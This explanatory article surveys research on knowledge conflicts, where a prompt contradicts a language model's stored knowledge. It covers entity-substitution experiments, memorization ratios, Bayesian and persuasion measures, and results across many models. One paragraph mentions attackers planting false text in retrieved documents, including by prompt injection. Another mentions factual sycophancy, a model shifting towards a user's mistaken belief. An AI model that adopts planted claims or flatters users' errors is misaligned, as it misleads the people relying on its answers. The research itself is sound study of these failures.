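# When a prompt contradicts what a language model has learned

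## What a language model has stored and what the prompt tells it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. When someone asks it a factual question, it can draw on what it learned from its training text and on the prompt, which may contain the user's own claims, a pasted document or web search results. Often the two sources agree, or only one is relevant. When they disagree, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Since about 2021, they have run many experiments to find out which source different models follow, and under what conditions.

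Neither the model's stored knowledge nor the prompt should always take precedence. An assistant has to use the news articles in its prompt to be useful on recent events, but it will pass on hoaxes if it repeats every article.

### Parameters, context and retrieval

A model's parameters are the numbers, billions of them in most current systems, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Training stores facts in those numbers as a by-product. A model trained on enough text about Hungary, for instance, will probably continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). Papers call such facts parametric knowledge, or memory. A plainer term is stored knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from its parameters alone.

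The context is everything in the prompt, including the user's statements, any documents and the earlier turns of the conversation. It can change the model's answer for as long as it remains in the prompt, but it does not change the model's parameters.

Researchers find out what a model has stored by asking it a question and supplying nothing else, as in an exam taken without the textbook. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the name "closed-book question answering" for this and tested how well T5, an early Google language model, could do it. A single question of this kind is a closed-book probe.

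A language model's stored knowledge stops growing when training stops, and retraining is expensive, as Augenstein notes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025). The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question, in a document collection or on the web, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In *NanoKnow* (2026), every size of nanochat, a family of small open models, answered far more questions correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The relative gain was smaller for the larger models because they had already stored more of the answers.

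But retrieval adds a new answer without removing the old one. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) regard conflicts as inevitable for this reason.

In one example from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They put the altered passage in the prompt and asked whom the US fought in World War I. The model still answered "Germany". That answer is true, but the altered passage doesn't contain it, so the model must have got it from somewhere else.

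### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The Taiwan example is what Xu and colleagues call a context-memory conflict, in which the context contradicts stored knowledge. One sentence is enough to create such a conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) places "The capital of France is London" before a question about the capital of France. That sentence is a contrary premise, which is a claim in the context that contradicts the model's stored answer, whether or not the stored answer is right. In papers, "knowledge conflict" without further detail usually refers to a context-memory conflict.

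An inter-context conflict arises between passages in the same prompt. For example, a search may return last year's article alongside this year's, or a careful report alongside a hoax. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 5,781 such cases and tested seven models on them. On the cases that mix misinformation with sound evidence, the best model, GPT-5, picked the correct answer 61.5% of the time. In practice, inter-context conflicts are hard to separate from context-memory conflicts, because one of the conflicting passages often agrees with what the model has stored, and Xu and colleagues report several studies in which models tend to favour that passage.

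The third possibility is an intra-memory conflict, in which the model's stored knowledge is inconsistent. Models are trained on millions of documents that contradict one another, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes their different answers to similar questions mainly to this training data. A user can expose the conflict by rephrasing a question, without adding a document to the prompt. This also matters for context-memory experiments, which assume that the model has one stored answer for the context to contradict.

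### Four situations that look alike

A contrary premise can reach a model for quite different reasons. Take a model whose training ended in 2025. It has stored that Argentina are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. (Fouilhé and colleagues use this as their example of a fact that expires.)

A user might ask the model to suppose something without claiming it is true, as in "If Brazil had won the 2026 final, how many World Cups would Brazil have?" To reach the right answer, six, the model must add the imagined win in the prompt to the five real titles stored in its parameters. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes two recurring failures on such questions. In context-ignoring, the model answers as if the prompt contained no supposition. In context-overfitting, it accepts the premise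 but fails to use the stored facts that the question also requires.

Or the prompt might contain a genuine update, say a match report of Spain's victory. Here the model should drop Argentina and answer Spain.

Or the user might misremember the final and write that Brazil won it. The model should not go along with this. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) calls a shift towards a user's mistaken and unsupported belief factual sycophancy. But the model's stored answer, Argentina, is also wrong by now, so insisting on it would be another mistake. The most the model can properly do is express doubt and suggest checking.

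The last situation is planted misinformation. Someone edits a web page to state that Brazil won, hoping a search component will fetch it. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who put false text into retrieved documents and conversations, sometimes by prompt injection, which means hiding claims or commands in material the model will process. A model in this position should keep the answer it learned and preferably warn the user that the text looks suspect.

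The supposition is usually marked by an "if" or a "suppose", but the other three may look identical in the text. To the model in question, "Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final" and "Brazil beat Argentina in the 2026 final" are equally contrary premises, and nothing in its parameters separates the true one from the false one. It has to use other evidence, such as who is making the claim and whether anything else in the prompt supports it. The type of fact also helps. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, which never change, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. A claim that a country has a new prime minister could well be an update, but a claim that the US fought Taiwan in 1917 could not, because past events don't change.

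Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct, because the model has no direct access to the truth. Support and correctness can differ, since good evidence sometimes points to a falsehood and a baseless guess is sometimes right. This seems the only fair way to judge the model, though it may not reassure a user who acted on a false answer.

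Researchers recommend opposite behaviour because they have different situations in mind. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, hold that relevant context should always take priority over stored knowledge, because the world keeps changing. That rule is sensible when the context contains an update, but poor when it contains text planted to mislead the model. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) pursues separately more reliance on stored knowledge when the context misleads and more reliance on the context when stored knowledge is out of date. Xu and colleagues complain that many proposed remedies work against each other because their designers do not separate these two cases.

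### Faithful answers and accurate answers

An answer is faithful to the context if the context supports it, even if the context is false, and factually accurate if it is correct about the world. With the altered passage in the prompt, "Taiwan" is faithful but false, while "Germany" is accurate but unfaithful. An experimenter testing whether a model reads its documents will count "Taiwan" as a success, and one worried about hoaxes will count it as a failure, so a reported figure for "errors" means little unless readers know which standard the experimenter used.

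A response can be correct but unfaithful to the supplied evidence even when nobody has tampered with anything. Yang and colleagues score faithfulness by splitting a response into small claims and measuring the share that the evidence supports, and they point out that a true response can score badly. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both standards precisely for answers that a grader compares with a short reference answer. An answer is unfaithful if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. It is incorrect only if one of its claims contradicts the reference, or is a specific factual claim that is false. Suppose the reference is just "Germany" and the model replies "Germany, on which the US declared war on April 6, 1917". The reply is correct but unfaithful, because the reference contains no date.

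Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic graders, some of them language models, with human labels on 900 answers from language models. For most pairings of grader and answering model, the grader agreed more closely with the humans when instructed to check correctness than when instructed to check faithfulness.

Their correctness criterion assumes a trustworthy reference. If the Taiwan passage were the reference, "Germany" would fail both tests. A conflict experiment therefore needs a reference from outside the prompt to measure factual accuracy.

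### Two ways of counting

When an experimenter puts a premise in the prompt that contradicts what the model has learned, the model's answer may match the stored answer, the contextual answer, or neither.

The context-following rate is the share of all conflict items on which the model gives the contextual answer. The memorization ratio, which comes from Longpre and colleagues, compares only the two rival answers:

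M = stored / (stored + contextual)

A memorization ratio of 0 means that the model never gave the stored answer, and a ratio of 1 means that it never gave the contextual one. Suppose a model faces 100 conflict items and gives 20 stored answers, 50 contextual answers and 30 others. Its context-following rate is 50%, and its memorization ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 0.29. A second model that gives 28 stored answers, 70 contextual answers and 2 others has the same ratio, 28 / 98, even though far fewer of its answers were neither stored nor contextual.

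Longpre and colleagues read 40 of those missing answers and found that 19 were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage, while 8 were the stored or contextual answer in a wording that their exact-match scoring had missed. So the leftover group mixes real confusion with faults in the scoring, and leaving it out hides both. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) keeps "neither" as a separate category and then repeats the analysis twice, counting those answers first as stored and then as contextual. For the first model above, that would put the context-following rate between 50% and 80%. That range is wide, but it reflects what the experimenter knows more accurately than a single number would.

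### Why a closed-book probe comes first

Both measures are misleading if the model never learned the fact. A model with no stored answer will usually repeat the passage, which gets the same score as following the passage despite a conflicting stored answer.

A model can have a low memorization ratio because it has stored few of the answers, even if it usually sticks to those it has stored. For example, a model might have stored the answers to only 40 of 100 questions with altered passages. On those 40, it gives the stored answer 24 times and the passage's answer 16 times. On the other 60, it gives the passage's answer 57 times and something else 3 times. Its memorization ratio over all 100 questions is 24 / (24 + 16 + 57), or about 0.25, which makes it seem open to correction. On the 40 questions where the passage contradicted a stored answer, the ratio is 24 / 40, or 0.60.

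Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, from the small and old GPT-2 and Pythia families up to Qwen3 and Ministral-3, with contrary statements about capitals, authors, company founders and other facts. When the prompt named the wrong author for a book, the smaller models almost never gave the real one. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled 0% of the authors even without a contrary statement, so they had no stored answer to override. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of capitals and official languages without a contrary statement, so those results do reflect a conflict between the stored answer and the one in the prompt.

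Each model has stored different facts, so the probe has to be run again for each one. Xu and colleagues attach this warning to the context-memory datasets they list, because the same altered passage may contradict what one model has stored and contain information that another has not stored. Shaier and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model answers correctly without context. They add that when a model has the fact wrong, the "false" answer in the altered passage may happen to match the model's own answer, so that the passage accidentally agrees with the model instead of contradicting it.

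Not every study first checks whether a model can answer a question without a passage. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that their models answered correctly when given the original passage. This shows that a model can answer the question, but it might have found the answer in the passage. Jeripity Venkata asks each question on its own before introducing any conflict, which is safer.

Even a careful probe can miss a fact that the model has learned. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model learned capitals from plain statements of the form "The capital of X is", and the experimenters then requested the same capitals in sixteen wordings. "Indeed, the capital of X is" produced the right city 99.5% of the time, "X's capital is" did so 3.9% of the time, and the bare label "Capital of X:" never did. An experimenter who had tried only the label would have concluded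 that the model knew no capitals and discarded every item on which a conflict was possible. Testing each fact in several wordings reduces this risk with little extra work.

A passage in the prompt can also change a model's answer without contradicting what the model has learned. Jeripity Venkata cites work by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which six models failed to repeat correct closed-book answers in over 60% of cases when context preceded the question, even if that context was irrelevant. If a model stops giving its stored answer after a contrary premise is added, that is therefore weak evidence that the premise itself caused the change. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs to run the same question a third time, with a passage of similar length about something else.

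## A probabilistic account of when a contrary premise should win

A conflict experiment shows which answer a model gives, but not which answer it should give. The answer it should give depends on how reliable its stored answer is and how good the evidence in the prompt is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. Real models may not follow this rule, but we can compare their answers with those of an ideal reader who does.

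### Odds before and after reading

Suppose that only two answers are possible, the stored one and the one in the passage. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

These are the odds of the passage's answer against the stored answer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of coming across this passage if its claim is true, divided by the probability of coming across it if the stored answer is true.

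Suppose a passage is 20 times likelier if its claim is true than if the stored answer is. If the odds before reading (the prior odds) are 99:1 in favour of the stored answer, the passage cuts them to 99:20, and the stored answer keeps a probability of 99/119, or about 83%. If the prior odds are only 3:1, they become 3:20, and the stored answer's probability is 3/23, or about 13%. The passage's claim should win whenever the likelihood ratio, here 20, exceeds the prior odds in favour of the stored answer, so the same passage should override a shaky answer but not a well-established fact.

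The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Two unconnected passages of this quality have a joint ratio of 400, which would lower the probability of even the 99:1 answer to about 20%. A second copy of the same article should change almost nothing, because a copy is about as likely to turn up whether the article is right or wrong.

Popularity affects the prior odds. The capital of France appears many thousands of times in training data and the mayor of a small town perhaps once, so a contrary sentence should overturn the model's answer about the mayor more easily. Studies of popularity broadly find this pattern. But the prior odds should reflect how often the model is right, which may differ from how confident it is. Suppose the answers to which a model gives 99% are correct only 80% of the time. The proper prior odds are then 4:1, and the passage should reduce the probability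 of the stored answer to 17%. An overconfident model that applied the rule perfectly, but started from 99%, would leave it at 83% and so favor the stored answer too strongly.

The source and coherence of a passage both affect its likelihood ratio. A national statistics office seldom publishes a false population figure, so its report has a high ratio. A hoaxer would write the same page whatever the truth was, so a known hoax has a ratio close to 1. Coherence is evidence only to the extent that false accounts tend to be incoherent, and a language model can write a coherent false account. This matters because such fluent passages prove very persuasive in later experiments.

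Real models respond to the source partly as the rule suggests. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* put 3,462 false claims into 19 wordings each and analysed the responses of 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Appeals to an authority such as the World Factbook were significantly more persuasive than a random wording, while "might be" and "My brother believes" were significantly less so. But a wording addressed to a small child, beginning "Okay sweetie", was also among the persuasive ones, although it gives no obvious reason to think the claim is more likely to be true.

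### A supposition is not evidence

A user is equally likely to write "Suppose London is the capital of France" whether or not it is true, so the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and Bayes' rule would leave the stored answer unchanged. But "Paris" would be the wrong reply to a question about the capital asked within the supposition, because the user has stipulated the answer and wants to know what follows from it. Within the supposition, the probability that London is the capital is 1, and evidence about the real France should not lower it.

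Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this distinction with coin tosses. They either told a model that a source reported a certain probability of heads or instructed it to assume that probability. They then showed it sixteen new tosses, which should lead it to revise a reported probability but not an assumed one. Six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. None revised the assumed probability, and all except Llama-3.1-8B revised the reported one. When asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, all six revised the reported probability, but four also revised the assumed one. The two questions have the same correct answer, so the wording should not have mattered.

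### Persuasion and susceptibility

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) proposed two measures of how far contexts move a model's answers. Both use the probabilities that the model gives to all possible answers, so they can detect a shift too small to change the final answer. Unlike the memorization ratio, they also work when the context agrees with the stored answer.

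The persuasion score of a context is the divergence between the answer distributions with and without it. For a context c, a question q and possible answers a, it is

persuasion(c) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

where the sum runs over all the answers. The score is 0 if the context changes nothing. Suppose a model gives its stored answer a probability of 0.9 and the rival answer 0.1, and a passage shifts these to 0.2 and 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the score is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1), or about 1.97 bits. (Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 1.36 nats.)

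Each entity, such as France in a question about its capital, has a susceptibility score. This score is the average persuasion score over all contexts, weighted by each context's probability. It equals the mutual information between contexts and answers, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the model's answer.

Strictly, the distribution "without" the context in these formulas is an average over contexts, not the closed-book answer. If half the contexts give answer distributions of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half give (0.2, 0.8), the average is (0.55, 0.45) and the susceptibility is about 0.40 bits. If every context gave (0.9, 0.1), the susceptibility would be 0.

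### What Du and colleagues found

They took 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, from YAGO, a public database. For each kind, they chose 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They wrote 600 contexts. A third were plain ("The capital of X is Y"), a third assertive ("definitely") and a third negated ("is not"). They used two open questions and two yes–no questions for each fact.

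Du and colleagues tested six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are weak by current standards, but their training text is public, so the researchers could count how often an entity and its answer occurred near each other. To save computation, they looked only at the probabilities of the next token, the small piece of text that the model would produce first.

Familiar entities were less susceptible, as the odds account predicts, though not for every kind of fact. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes–no. The difference generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Frequency in the training text correlated only weakly with susceptibility (−0.23). A clearer pattern was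 that the highest scores fell as entity and answer occurred together more often, while rare pairs had both high and low scores.

Relevant contexts, which mentioned the entity in the question, were significantly more persuasive than irrelevant ones for 95–100% of open questions and 83–100% of yes–no questions, depending on the model. An ideal reader would also find relevant contexts more persuasive, since a sentence about Slovenia's capital is no evidence about Peru's.

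Assertive contexts were more persuasive than plain ones for most yes–no questions but for few open questions. This fits the odds account badly, because if "definitely" made a claim more credible, it should do so for both kinds of question. Du and colleagues suspect that the models may associate "definitely" with "Yes". *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* later asked each yes–no question in both directions, so that a preference for "Yes" could not be mistaken for persuasion. Emphatic claims then no longer ranked significantly above a random wording.

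Negation changed the persuasion score significantly for 88% of yes–no questions and 74% of open ones in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but raised some scores and lowered others. Du and colleagues also tried their measures on two applied problems. Answers about pairs of famous enemies were less susceptible to context than answers about pairs of friends, and answers about masculine names were more susceptible than answers about feminine ones when the contexts swapped gender stereotypes.

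### A large shift can go the wrong way

The persuasion score measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Suppose a model is evenly split between Germany and Taiwan, and a passage names Taiwan. The passage scores 0.53 bits if it moves the model to 90% Taiwan, and the same if it backfires and moves the model to 90% Germany. The score also depends on where the model starts. A passage that moves it from 10% Taiwan to 90% scores 2.54 bits, although the final probability is the same as when the model starts at 50%.

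Du and colleagues checked their persuasion score in the 6.9-billion-parameter model by comparing contexts whose answer the model adopted with contexts that left the original answer in place. The first group scored significantly higher for only 59% of open questions and 34% of yes–no questions. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the model adopted a passage's answer.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced the score with one that measures how far a passage moves the model toward a chosen answer. In its simplest form, the score is the increase in that answer's probability, so the successful passage about Taiwan would score +0.4 and the one that backfired −0.4. A more general version can give credit for near misses, so that when the target is five stars, four counts as better than two.

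Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, objected to relying on the first token, because different answers can start with the same token and a single answer can be phrased in ways that start with different tokens. Their version samples several complete answers, groups them by meaning, and compares the groups with and without the context.

Knowing how strongly two sources disagree is also not enough to decide between them. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove this for symmetric divergences, which have the same value when the two distributions are swapped. They tested it on AdaCAD, which pushes a model's answer more strongly towards the context when such a divergence is larger. When the context was wrong, AdaCAD pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards it about as strongly whether the model could answer correctly on its own (0.375 on average) or not (0.367).

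They recommend adding a prior for how often a setting's contexts are right. Suppose a system gives the passage's answer a 40% probability in a setting where one context in four is right, and then moves to a setting where three in four are right. The odds that a context is right rise ninefold, from 1:3 to 3:1. The odds of the answer also rise ninefold, from 2:3 to 6:1, which is a probability of about 86%.

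Pham Van and Tran combined this adjustment with estimates of how reliable the model's own statements were. On the benchmark they used for development, their system with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 45.3 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), against 29.4 for the best alternative. On questions about housing law, it scored 2.0, against 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. The model's own answers to these questions were mostly wrong to begin with, which limits how much a good rule for weighing them against the prompt can help.

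### Does the model compute anything like this?

A single before-and-after comparison can't test the odds account, because some likelihood ratio will always fit. The shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8) turns odds of 9:1 into 1:4, which implies a ratio of 36. Testing the account requires applying the same ratio to another case. If the stored answer to a different question starts at odds of 3:1, an equally good passage should reduce them to 1:12, a probability of about 8%.

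Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) made predictions of this general kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely its next answer was to fit too. In some runs they also altered the network's internal activity. A formula that adds evidence to prior odds on a logarithmic scale predicted held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. But the experiment tested personas rather than facts, and the formula lets each new example count for less than the one before, which Bayes' rule does not require when the examples are independent.

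Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly update as Bayes' rule prescribes when they see a series of coin flips. The models' errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin.

The probabilistic account describes how models handle facts less well. Marjanović and colleagues tested three chat models of about 7 billion parameters on static, temporal and disputable facts. An ideal reader should accept an update most readily for a fact that often changes, but contexts shifted the models most on static facts. According to Augenstein, a fact's changeability predicted resistance more consistently than its popularity did. Part of this pattern could come from the measure, a divergence that tends to be smaller when the model starts out undecided.

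Even a good fit would not show that a model weighs evidence. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 3 to one token's score multiplies its odds relative to any other token by about 20. A network that added 3 to the score of whatever name had just appeared in the prompt would reproduce both worked cases, the 83% and the 13%, without assessing the passage. It would also treat a census and a hoax alike, so varying the quality of the source is a better test than measuring the size of the shift. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses the vocabulary of belief revision but rightly makes no claim about what happens inside the model.

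Li and colleagues found another way to separate an estimate from the amount of evidence behind it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads. If an observer began with no view about the coin, one more head should raise the estimate to 60% in the short series but only to 51% in the long one. They therefore gave models 64 tosses, added 16 more, and used the change in the estimate to calculate how many tosses the earlier evidence had counted for.

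An ideal observer would give the 64 tosses a weight of 64. Nine open models gave them a weight between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Three of the models did much better when they reasoned in writing first. They wrote down the old totals and added the new ones, and then gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67 with either kind of prompt.

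Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both the totals and the full list a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times as much weight as the full list. Claude Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users cannot switch off, so it may have done the sum before answering.

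## Experiments that replace one entity in a passage

Longpre and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, used a program to produce the sentence in which the United States declares war on Taiwan. The program takes a question, a passage and the correct answer, and replaces the answer in the passage with another name, date or number, leaving the rest unchanged. This method is called entity substitution. In their 2024 survey, Shaier and colleagues call it the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. Researchers were still building new datasets with it in 2026.

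### From a question to an altered passage

The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, and from NewsQA, which has questions about news articles. The program keeps only questions whose answers are named entities, and sorts those answers into people, dates, numbers, organizations and locations. This excludes questions that ask for a reason or an explanation. The program then replaces every mention of the answer in the passage.

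Longpre and colleagues chose the substitutes in four ways. In one example, the question is whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and in the original passage Saint Peter guards them.

| Substitution | Source of the new answer | "Saint Peter" becomes | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | An answer of the same type in the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type in the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
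| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| None | (original passage) | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The last two columns are based on 80 to 100 examples of each kind, which the researchers graded themselves. They counted a substitute as fluent if it fitted the passage grammatically. To test correctness, the grader read the altered passage, highlighted the answer to the question, and checked whether the highlighted text was the substitute.

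The standard test is corpus substitution, which replaces an entity in the passage with another of the same type from the same dataset. A type swap uses an entity of a different type, deliberately making the passage nonsensical, to test whether the model notices. Alias substitution uses another name for the same entity. Because this contradicts nothing, it shows how much the edit alone affects the model.

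"Fluent" here means little more than grammatical. "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917" is grammatical, but anyone who knows what happened on that date will notice the error.

### How the T5 readers answered

Longpre and colleagues mostly used versions of T5, which they fine-tuned, or trained further, on the single task of answering questions from a passage. Such a model is called a reader. Each training question came with the passage that a search system ranked highest, whether or not it contained the answer. At test time the researchers skipped the search and supplied either the correct passage or its altered version.

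They tested each reader on its own training questions, on new questions whose answers had also been answers in training, on new questions whose answers had not, and on the other dataset.

After corpus substitution, the reader trained on Natural Questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time and rarely gave the substitute more than 50% of the time. The reader trained on NewsQA still gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

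The memorization ratio was much higher when the answers were familiar. For a reader trained on Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions with familiar answers, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On NewsQA it was 9.3%.

The conference poster by Longpre and colleagues describes the 29.5% as how often the models repeat the original answer, but it is a memorization ratio, which counts only the answers that match either the original or the substitute. If the models gave the original answer 20% of the time on those questions, a ratio of 29.5% implies that they gave the substitute about 48% of the time and something else about 32%.

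Some of these other answers were strange. One altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the reader answered "the oiled bird", though the name means "the crazy chicken". Another gave the number of American farmers as "1000 sq metres", and the reader picked 757,900, which the passage gave as the number of agricultural workers.

The conflict can't explain all of this. Even when the substitute was only an alias, the reader gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. The researchers read 40 of these other answers and found that 16 were the original answer in different words, which didn't count under their exact-match scoring.

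They also tested RoBERTa, a model that can only select a phrase from the passage. It almost never gave the original answer, since the altered passage no longer contained it, but at least 15% of its answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, and on NewsQA 27% did. So preventing a model from using its stored answer does not guarantee that it finds the one in the passage.

A drop in the reader's confidence is a poor warning that it has ignored the passage, and so a poor basis for declining to answer. On its training questions, the T5 reader was less confident with the altered passage than with the original in 74% of cases. Its confidence dropped in 87% of the cases where it gave some other answer, but in only 63% of those where it went back to the original answer.

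### What made the readers ignore the passage

Larger models answered from memory more often. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On familiar items, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. The ratio also rose for the 11-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar answers, which it could not have learned from fine-tuning. All four are T5 models fine-tuned in the same way, so the trend may not hold for chat models, which later comparisons of model size cover.

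The researchers also trained some readers on lower-ranked passages, which contain the answer less often. The worse the training passages were, the more often the reader later gave its stored answer. This makes sense because a reader that keeps receiving useless passages can only improve by memorizing the answers. When every training passage contained the answer, the memorization ratio was much lower. In terms of the odds account, the readers behaved as if they had learned how reliable their passages usually were and applied that estimate to a test in which the passages always contained an answer.

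The researchers took questions about people and sorted the possible replacements into five groups by fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. The more famous the replacement, the more often the model gave it as the answer. With obscure replacements, the model more often gave the original answer or a third one. The replacement's fame made less difference for unfamiliar answers.

Resistance was strongest for type swaps. When a textual answer replaced a date or a number in a familiar item, the reader gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. This is reasonable, since "the United Nations" can't be the answer to a question about a year. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such readers may be partly robust to planted misinformation. But when the original answer was unfamiliar, memorization was low for every combination of types, so this robustness seems to depend on having already learned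 the answer.

As a remedy, they enlarged the reader's training set by 25% with corpus-substituted copies of the training passages that contained an answer. The memorization ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on NewsQA. Accuracy on unaltered passages rose from 32.9% to 40.0% for questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, as expected if the reader could no longer rely on memorized answers.

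The test set used the same kind of alterations as the training set, so the drop to 2.6% may partly reflect training on this particular edit. Later training experiments use a wider range of conflicts.

### Altering some of many passages

A search system normally supplies more than one passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) tested models with up to 100. Its main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, uses a 770-million-parameter version of T5 to process each passage separately, then combines the results to write an answer.

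Models trained and tested with 100 passages rarely gave the original answer when it was replaced in every passage. Their memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For models trained and tested with one passage, the ratios were 14.1% and 34.8%.

This seems to result from training with many passages, rather than from many passages overriding the stored answer at test time. A reader trained with 100 passages and tested with only one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions. The retrieved passages contained the answer for 88.7% of questions when there were 100 passages and 48.5% when there was one, so the reader had learned that the answer was usually in the passages. This agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding about search quality.

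Chen and colleagues then varied the proportion of passages they altered. On average, 16.7 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the correct answer. The researchers chose 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these at random and replaced the answer with the same substitute in each. The table gives the results for a subset of the questions, with a random substitute of the same type as the answer. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

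| Passages altered | Original answer | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | 92% |
| 50% | 51.8% | 24.7% | 23.5% | 68% |
| 75% | 27.9% | 43.0% | 29.1% | 39% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 65.3% | 32.3% | 4% |

The reader gave the substitute answer more often as the share of altered passages rose, but it favored the original more than the passage counts would predict. When half the passages were altered, it gave the original answer about twice as often as the substitute. When three quarters were altered, it gave the substitute only about 1.5 times as often as the original, although three times as many passages contained the substitute. In all three cases that mixed original and altered passages, the odds of the original answer were two to four times what the passage counts alone would give. The preference for the original was stronger on TriviaQA,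 where the reader chose the original 59% of the time and the substitute 15% of the time when half the passages were altered.

However, the reader's answers depended on which passages were altered, not just how many. Altering a random quarter of them changed about 8% of its answers, while altering the quarter that the search system or the reader ranked highest changed about 30%. In another test, the researchers altered every passage except the one to which the reader gave the most attention. The reader still gave the original answer more often than the substitute, by 41% to 33%, although about fifteen other passages named the substitute.

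Mixing altered and unaltered passages also had little effect on the reader's confidence. Its confidence in the correct answer fell for about half of the Natural Questions items, whether the researchers altered a quarter of the passages or all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader uses its stored knowledge to break ties. To find out where that knowledge came from, they separated questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data from the rest. With every passage altered, the memorization ratio was 4.1% for answers in the fine-tuning data and 0.45% for the others, so almost all of the remaining memorization came from fine-tuning.

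But with half the passages altered, the ratio was 71% for familiar answers and 62% for unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning therefore explains only a small part of the original's advantage in mixed evidence. The rest could come from what T5 learned before fine-tuning, or from the altered passages being less convincing than the untouched ones.

### The rest of the passage still fits the old answer

An edit that changes only the answer leaves the clues to the original answer in place. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes an altered passage in which most of Ireland leaves the United Kingdom "In 1971, after the Irish War of Independence". That war ended in 1921, and Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered 1922, the actual year. In another example, the altered passage has Neal Dahlen playing Hiccup, the young Viking in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*, but Llama-3.1-8B named the real actor,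 Jay Baruchel.

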